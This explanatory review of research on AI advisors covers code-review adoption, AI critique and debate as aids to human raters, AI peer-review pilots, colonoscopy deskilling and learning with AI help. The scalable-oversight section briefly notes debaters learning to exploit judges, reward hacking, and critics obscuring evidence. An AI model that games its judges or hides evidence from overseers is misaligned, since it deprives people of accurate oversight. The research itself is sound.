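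Whether a human or an AI wrote the comment mattered more than whether it contained code. Programmers acted on human comments without code about three times as often as on AI comments that were mostly code. They presumably expected a colleague's comment to be worth reading, and they may have needed that colleague's approval. The AI tools used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so programmers also had more reason to doubt their comments than they would a current model's.

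*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects and found a similar gap for proposed fixes. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested.

The gap partly reflects how often each kind of reviewer makes suggestions. AI reviewers proposed code in 57% of the conversations they started, compared with 21% for human reviewers. A person who is unsure how to fix something can ask a question or just describe the problem, but most of the AI reviewers proposed a fix almost by default.

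Programmers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from human reviewers. These numbers were close because the AI reviewers made many more suggestions. Programmers also had to sort through about 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't use, compared with 11,000 from people.

### Why adoption doesn't measure correctness

A low adoption rate doesn't mean most of the AI's comments were wrong. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. They found that 28.7% were incorrect, and another 16.4% were unnecessary or concerned a problem the programmer had already dealt with. But in 24.0% of cases the programmer applied a different fix, so the AI had apparently flagged a real problem and only its proposed fix was unsuitable.

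The same thing could happen with the festival's spreadsheet. The checker proposes extending the total to row 14, but the treasurer knows the venue will return the deposit and relabels the total "without deposit" instead. An adoption count would record this as a rejected suggestion, even though the flag led to a useful correction. It would have recorded a success if the treasurer had accepted the new formula without thinking about the deposit.

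The sample of 383 also leaves out most conversations that an AI reviewer starts, because about 85% of them end after its first comment. Programmers may have ignored those comments because they were wrong, too minor to discuss, or buried among many others, but we can't tell which from the lack of a reply.

In Meta's trials, code authors probably turned down some patches that would have worked. On a test set of clear review comments with known solutions, GPT-4o's patch exactly matched the human one 59% of the time, but authors in the trials applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw. Part of the gap may be because real comments are messier than the test set, and because Meta couldn't detect every case where an author used a patch after editing it.

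Adopted changes aren't always improvements. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions increased code size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. The average differences were small, and extra code is sometimes necessary, but a tool could raise its adoption rate with long, plausible patches that make a program harder to maintain.

A programmer's experience affects adoption too. In Sun and colleagues' data, programmers with few earlier contributions to a project acted on about 16% of specific AI comments, while the most experienced acted on 3.3%. Newcomers may make more of the mistakes that an AI can catch, or they may be less able to tell when its advice is wrong, and adoption rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

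Cursor's AI reviewer, one of the products in Zhong and colleagues' study, comes close to being flag-only. It identified a weakness without suggesting an improvement in 86.4% of the sampled comments, compared with 4.6% for AI reviewers overall. The share of its conversations that led to related code changes didn't differ significantly from the overall figure of 31.2%. Omitting the fix therefore didn't obviously make programmers less likely to act, although Sun and colleagues' results might suggest that it would.

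But almost all of the Cursor reviewer's comments concerned defects, whereas most of the other AI reviewers devoted about half of theirs to general improvements to the code. Programmers have more reason to deal with a bug than with an awkward variable name, and this may have made up for the missing fix. A company could separate the effect of the fix from the effect of the comment's subject by having one AI write every comment with a fix, hiding the fix in a random half of reviews, and testing the finished code for bugs instead of counting how many suggestions people accepted.

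## Critique and debate as aids to people who judge AI output

AI companies train language models partly on people's ratings. A rater scores an answer or picks the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to produce highly rated answers. This works only if raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If they don't notice that a polished summary leaves out the main point, the model learns to write more summaries like it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long to judge unaided. One of the simplest is to give them an AI-written critique of the work.

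The AI critics often proposed fixes as well as flagging problems. Oversight still seems like an ideal setting for flagging problems alone, because a rater can give flawed output a low score without repairing it.

### Why a single flaw is easier to check

Suppose an AI draws up a conference schedule that has to meet 200 requirements, such as never booking a speaker into two rooms at once, and the schedule breaks one of them. An organizer who checks requirements at random has to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one. If a critic identifies it, the organizer has to check only that requirement.

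Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use a schedule like this as the running example in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a mathematical analysis of how a person with limited time can check the claims of a far more capable AI. They point out that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the organizer misreads one requirement in 100, 190 checks of a valid schedule will turn up at least one imaginary clash about 85% of the time. A good critique can therefore prevent mistakes as well as save time.

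This only helps confirm a fault. If the critic finds nothing, the organizer must still check the 200 requirements or trust the critic. Some work also doesn't divide neatly into small checks. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw a single step of a longer argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

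### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the main early experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be, and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, including some with a deliberately planted flaw that was hard to spot.

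| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per deliberately misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People with AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws overall than people without them, in about the same time. That increase alone is weak evidence that critiques help, because people can click on a critique without thinking, and most of the extra flaws were minor. The planted flaws are better evidence, because the person who wrote each misleading summary knew which flaws the others should find. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

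The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers. When people compared two critiques for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. The approach depends on people being able to check whether a critique is true, which isn't quite the same as ranking critiques. People also needed at most about ten minutes to judge the summaries, so the results may not carry over to work that is too hard for them to judge unaided.

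### When a model can rate an answer but not explain the rating

A model may rate an answer as poor without being able to point to what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by using the same model in three ways:

- As a generator, it wrote one answer.
- As a discriminator, it wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw.
- As a critic, it wrote two answers and criticized both. A person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the answer with the less serious flaws won.

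Suppose single summaries average 5.0 out of 7, summaries chosen by the discriminator average 5.4, and summaries chosen through critiques average 5.2. The discriminator gains 0.4 over the generator, and the critiques gain 0.2. The 0.2 gap between discriminator and critic roughly measures what the model's ratings capture but its critiques leave out.

In the experiments, both the discriminator and the critiques usually improved on the generator. For summaries, the discriminator also did better than the critiques, and larger models didn't close that gap. Among simpler artificial tasks, the discriminator did better on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The model may have given some summaries low ratings because their writing style tends to go with mistakes, without having a specific flaw to name. The gap for summaries therefore doesn't necessarily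 mean that the model detected flaws and failed to mention them.

This is a problem for advisors that only flag problems. If a model rates a budget as probably wrong but can't locate the error, it can either leave the budget unflagged, which misleads the treasurer, or give a warning without details, which the treasurer can't easily check.

Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries. Large models' revisions were better than the originals, but small models' revisions were little or no better. Revising from a critique worked better than rewriting without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best-rated one may have worked better still, so a critique that helps a person notice a flaw may not be the best way to improve the text.

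### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. It is far behind current models at finding bugs, but the training method and the trade-off it exposed are still relevant.

Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether they caught the planted bug, whether they included made-up problems, and how useful they were overall. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

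Planting the bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a rater who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique missed it. In automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

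#### Catching more bugs and inventing more

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by having CriticGPT write many candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + w × number of passages criticized.

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 3.0 and criticizes two passages, while another has a rating of 2.4 and criticizes six. With w = 0.1 the scores are 3.2 and 3.0, so the short critique wins. With w = 0.2 they are 3.4 and 3.6, so the long one does. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best ratings for training. The answer presumably depends on how well raters can recognize an invented bug. (Asking for a fix can also add false alarms, as Jin and Chen found with AI code reviewers.)

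Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it produced more thorough critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone. The edited critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and they still contained more invented problems than critiques people wrote unaided. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering.

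The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found something to criticize.

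#### Fixes inside the critiques

Neither OpenAI project tested flags without fixes. In the published example of CriticGPT's work, ChatGPT had written code meant to restrict users to files in a safe folder. The critique explains why the code's check is insecure, then recommends a Python function to use instead. An example from the summary experiment also includes a fix: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

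In some of Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks, critiques had to include a fix. A critique of a sum had to give both the wrong digit and the right one, whereas a critique of a logic puzzle only had to name a condition that the answer broke. The fixes may have helped people judge the flags, for example by giving them a specific alternative to look up. They may also have made wrong critiques more convincing. The researchers didn't compare the same critiques with and without the fixes, so we can't tell whether either effect occurred.

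### When nobody answers the critic

A critic told to find flaws makes a one-sided case. Saunders and colleagues required their model to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, and they warn that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a sound critique of bad work. A second AI could argue the other side, for example by reminding the festival's treasurer that the venue may return the deposit listed in row 14.

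Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask it questions. An unopposed critic resembles a consultant assigned to argue that the work is flawed. The comparison isn't exact, because a critic can be allowed to find nothing wrong, and the judge can check a specific flaw it reports against the work.

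Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A critic could also obscure evidence by choosing which flaws to mention, which is one reason withholding fixes only partly limits an advisor's influence.

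#### A human trial of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate on people who often started out wrong. The 507 participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. Each chose between a true and a false statement, saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides or one side, and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

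| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, which is a reason to worry about any advisor that argues persuasively for one view.

The advantage of debate is less certain than the table suggests. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, and a rough comparison of their final accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.24. The debate group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and its final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.15). People changed their minds in the right direction more often than the wrong one, but they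 didn't become reliable judges.

People who were confident after reading a debate were right more often, though. Among all those who read a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organization could act on the confident judgments and send the rest to an expert.

Debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

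The study's questions were simple and depended on specialist facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them. Judging a large program or a scientific plan is much harder. The study also had no group that read an answer and only one critique of it, so it doesn't show whether one critique would have been enough.

### One critique or a full debate

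*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) separated the critique from the rest of the debate, but with AI judges. The study tested whether debate gives a better reward signal, meaning a more accurate label of "correct" or "incorrect" for training. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

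The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognizes correct answers and how well it recognizes incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Stronger AI and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Judges that checked for themselves, consultancy → debate |
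|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, though the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's argument. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell which of these conditions matters more, or whether both just reflect stronger models.

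Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and adding a second consultant to the programming tasks didn't match the effect of adding a critic. This is encouraging for simple critiques, since one independent objection takes much less work than a debate. But this critic could agree with the answer, unlike one that must always find a fault.

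The study measured the accuracy of labels and didn't train a model on them. A model trained to win debates might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 research in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite a study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing the task properly.

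### Withholding a verdict while suggesting fixes

A critic can recommend changes without giving an overall verdict. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for the 2026 meeting of the AI conference AAAI, in which each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews suggested improvements but gave no scores and didn't recommend accepting or rejecting a paper. In written comments about the pilot, the strength people mentioned most often was that the AI turned criticisms into revisions authors could make.

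In an optional survey, 13.8% of reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. About 47% thought it had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% thought it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Reviewers may not notice all the ways a review influences them. Because every paper had an AI review, there was no comparison group to show such influence.

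*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller pilot and argues that whoever writes a critique shouldn't automatically decide how much it counts. In the pilot, ChatGPT 5.1 criticized one paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025, without rating it. Four researchers then rated the paper based on that critique and could open the paper if they wanted to.

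| | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Four original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four people working from the AI's critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| The AI, when asked separately to rate the paper from its own critique | 8 |

On this scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance, 6 is just above it, and 8 is a clear accept. People's ratings were close together and well below the AI's, so they weren't simply guessing its verdict. Wang and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the critique, whose long list of strengths and weaknesses may have pushed everyone toward the middle.

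Two of the four never opened the paper. One of them justified a rating of 5 partly by noting that the AI hadn't identified any new technique, and so treated a gap in the AI's comments as evidence about an unread paper. Withholding the AI's rating therefore didn't ensure that people judged the paper for themselves. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work, but these answers don't show that their ratings were better.

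The critique in the pilot included fixes. Eight of its nine groups of weaknesses ended with a labeled suggestion, such as adding a missing comparison, so the pilot provides no evidence about hiding fixes. It also can't show the effect of hiding the AI's rating, because it used only one paper and had no group that saw the rating. An experiment could measure each effect separately by showing people the same critique with or without the rating, and with or without the suggestions.

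### What carries over to everyday advisors

Most of these studies measured how accurately people or AI systems judged an answer. The treasurer needs more than that, because a low score doesn't correct the festival's budget. The studies seldom checked whether people went on to fix the flaws. They also didn't test whether people could judge better on their own afterwards, or address who should be responsible for a bad decision.

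Another difference is that a rater judges an AI's answer, while the treasurer usually gets criticism of their own spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than their own. The treasurer may therefore have more to gain from criticism than a rater does, but may also be more inclined to argue with it.

The findings on how to write and test critiques should transfer better. A flag is more useful if it names something the user can check, and the advisor should be allowed to report that it found nothing wrong. Before releasing an advisor, its maker could measure whether it finds errors better than its intended users do, and whether those users check its claims. If either answer is no, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that having the advisor argue more won't help.

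The debate results also suggest an addition to a flag that takes little effort to write: the best reason to think the flag might be wrong. The treasurer's checker could write, "The total leaves out row 14. That would be correct if the venue is going to return the deposit." This gives the treasurer a specific question to settle before changing the formula, without proposing a fix.

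## Whether flag-only help preserves skill

Dealing with a fault takes two skills, noticing it and fixing it. If the total in cell B15 of a festival's spreadsheet leaves out row 14, the treasurer has to notice the omission and then write a formula that includes the row. A flag-only checker helps the treasurer notice the fault but leaves the repair to them. After three years with such a checker, the treasurer has repaired many formulas but has rarely had to look for a broken one.

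Flag-only design could therefore preserve the skill of solving problems while eroding the skill of finding them. People who say that flags preserve users' skill usually mean skill at solving. The best evidence on finding comes from studies of colonoscopy, and most of the evidence on solving comes from experiments with students and other learners.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. As in mammography, computer-aided detection (CAD) software only flags possible problems, here by drawing a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

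*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced the software in late 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done on days when it was off. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (p = 0.0089). In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad calls this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

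The software may not have caused the whole drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Patients examined without the software in the second period were also somewhat younger than those in the first, and younger people have fewer adenomas. If the software did cause the whole drop, that's alarming, because these endoscopists had an average of more than 27 years' experience and the change took a few months.

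After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was over 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They couldn't adjust for everything, because the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in 37% of cases and they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. Endoscopists at a center that nearly doubles its caseload may well hurry, and they would then find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

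Most of the drop also came from a few people. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. There's no obvious reason for the software to affect women more. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a natural return toward the average may explain the large drop at the centers with the highest initial rates, and it may also explain the drop among the women.

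The results from the days when the software was on don't show whether the endoscopists had lost skill. On those days they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% on days without the software and 28.4% before it was introduced. Two explanations fit these rates about equally well. The endoscopists may have got worse, with the software making up about half the loss. Or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, with the software giving its usual boost from a lower starting point.

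### What happened after the software was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, because this measure doesn't require a laboratory report.

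| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps while the software was on. Neither group's detection rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate at the start, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse and three got better.

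This is reassuring, but it leaves room for a fairly large loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This group was also about 17 months further into the study by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists got no measurable benefit from the software, perhaps because they ignored it, so they had little chance to become dependent on it.

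Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, and the Polish endoscopists may have looked less carefully once they were used to having help. That would be easier to reverse than a lost ability, though a patient examined on a day without the software would be no better off. The Norwegian study can't confirm a recovery, however, because nobody measured unaided detection during the middle phase, and it may never have fallen.

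A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The same endoscopists worked in both kinds of room. Across 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without the software didn't decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved at unaided detection, and the others showed no significant change.

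So continuing exposure doesn't always reduce unaided detection. But three years is long enough for people to improve for unrelated reasons, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the research team included developers of the software. (The editorial also describes the Polish drop as happening after the software's withdrawal, especially among less experienced endoscopists. In fact the software was still in use on other days, and all 19 were experienced.)

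Henry and East raise a different objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). In the Japanese data, endoscopists found more large adenomas and invasive cancers when they worked without the software. Henry and East suggest that the software's boxes may draw attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones, much as an AI's comments drew code reviewers to certain lines. The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the counts were small (31 cancers without the software, 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across, too big for the software to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

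Their answer is plausible for the cancers. The more general worry remains, because an endoscopist could maintain a good adenoma rate by getting better at spotting tiny growths while getting worse at something more important. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss of skill didn't show up in the lesions that matter most. But these lesions are rare enough that a real loss could have gone unnoticed.

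*Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for a result that rests on a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems about right. Flags may weaken people's ability to find problems themselves, but the three studies together don't establish that they usually do.

### Can flags teach people to find things?

A flag also shows the user what they should have seen, which could train a beginner's eye. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with the software and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training. The software-trained group spent about a minute longer looking and found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group.

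Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software worked like a mentor at the trainee's side. They see some value in its false alarms, because having to inspect each one may have given trainees the habit of looking carefully.

The software trained only three people, even though the study included 6,000 patients. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If endoscopists' true rates have a standard deviation of just five percentage points, two groups of three would differ by as much as these did about one time in five, even if the training made no difference. The researchers also didn't assign the trainees at random, and different mentors taught them.

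### Weighing the loss against the benefit

A loss of unaided skill matters less if the tool is nearly always available and helps. The largest study of that benefit is Dominitz, Gawron and McKee's *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2026). The US Veterans Health Administration gave detection software to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 that didn't have it yet. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a 4.9-point difference between the two changes.

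Other trials have had mixed results. In a meta-analysis summarized in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, but the rate for advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan in which the only significant increase was in one exploratory subgroup and came from very small adenomas.

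If the American gain and the Polish loss are both real and apply to the same endoscopists, they gain 4.9 points with the software and lose 6.0 without it. They would find more adenomas overall as long as they used the software in more than 55% of colonoscopies. At 80%, the average gain would be 0.8 × 4.9 − 0.2 × 6.0, or about 2.7 points. In a survey of 124 of the American endoscopists, about three quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

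This is only a rough guide because it mixes two very different groups of patients. On the Polish numbers alone, the software wouldn't improve overall detection at any level of use, since detection on days with it was still below the original rate. Even as a rough guide, it shows why a hospital might accept some deskilling, as long as it has a plan for the days when the software is down.

A quarter of the surveyed endoscopists worried about relying on the software too much. Dominitz shares some of that concern, particularly about trainees who might learn "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps". The American study didn't test endoscopists without the software after they had used it, so it can't show whether that happened.

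### Practicing with answers and practicing with hints

Endoscopists who use CAD still remove the polyps themselves, so we can learn little from colonoscopy about what happens to people who stop solving problems. The clearest comparison for that question is between AI that gives learners the answer and AI that makes them work it out.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school math students. One group practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and another used a version set up to give hints and withhold the answer. Compared with students who had no AI, the chatbot group scored 48% better during practice, and the hint group scored 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, the chatbot group did 17% worse than students who had never had it, while the safeguards in the hint version largely prevented this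 loss.

Besides making the hint version withhold answers, the researchers gave it the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes. This made its help better, which probably explains why its students did so much better during practice even though it didn't do the work for them. Those students ended up roughly level with students who had practiced from their books and notes, so the hint version prevented a loss without teaching them more.

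A newer set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), addresses the same question less directly. Participants worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

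In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments (585 people analyzed), those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group (p = 0.019). The gap was larger in a reading-comprehension experiment, 76% to 89%. People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for those who hadn't used it. These effects followed a session of about 15 minutes, so they look more like lost momentum than lost ability, and they resemble the way chess players played worse after someone had shown them a move.

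Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Second fraction experiment | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use the AI | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

The participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results can't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. People who ignored the AI (third row) had the same practice as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, although the groups' scores on a short, easy pretest didn't differ significantly. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers.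 Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether an AI that only asked guiding questions would avoid the damage.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came a little closer by varying the price of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the price was lower. Those who asked did worse later without the AI, and those who put in more independent effort gained more skill. Again, only the price was randomized, and people who find puzzles hard are likely to ask for more help and to do worse later, whatever the help does to them. Participants' scores with AI also overestimated their later scores without it, so anyone who judges a treasurer by spreadsheets that an AI helped to fix may overestimate the treasurer's competence.

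In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the correct solution appeared on the screen whenever someone in either group submitted a wrong answer. The control group, which did better at the end, therefore saw plenty of fixes, but only after attempting each problem. The experiment supports delaying the fix more than leaving it out, which fits the findings on students who wrote their own programming hints before reading GPT-4's.

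### When seeing the fix teaches more

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains that education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Effort during practice often helps people remember what they learn, but they learn very little when that effort makes no progress.

People can learn to write better from a finished answer. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practice writing cover letters with or without an AI tool that improved their drafts. Those who practiced with the AI put in less effort but did better on a later writing test taken without it. In a second experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written example did about as well as those who practiced with the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good letter.

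One likely reason a shown answer helps with cover letters but not with fractions is that the technique is visible in a good letter. A reader can see that the opening names the job and that each claim comes with an example, and can do the same next time. The answer "1/2" to a fraction problem contains none of the steps that led to it. By the same reasoning, a treasurer can learn how to set a range from "=SUM(B2:B14)", but learns nothing from an AI that replaces the old total with 19,600.

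The tests also differed. Liu and colleagues took the AI away without warning and measured persistence as well as accuracy. In the other experiment, people writing a test letter could draw on an example they had seen minutes earlier. Neither experiment shows what people could still do a month later.

### Marking errors or correcting them in a second language

Language teachers have argued for decades about whether to correct mistakes in students' writing or only mark them. Research on this question compares flags with fixes more directly than most AI studies do, though the feedback came from people.

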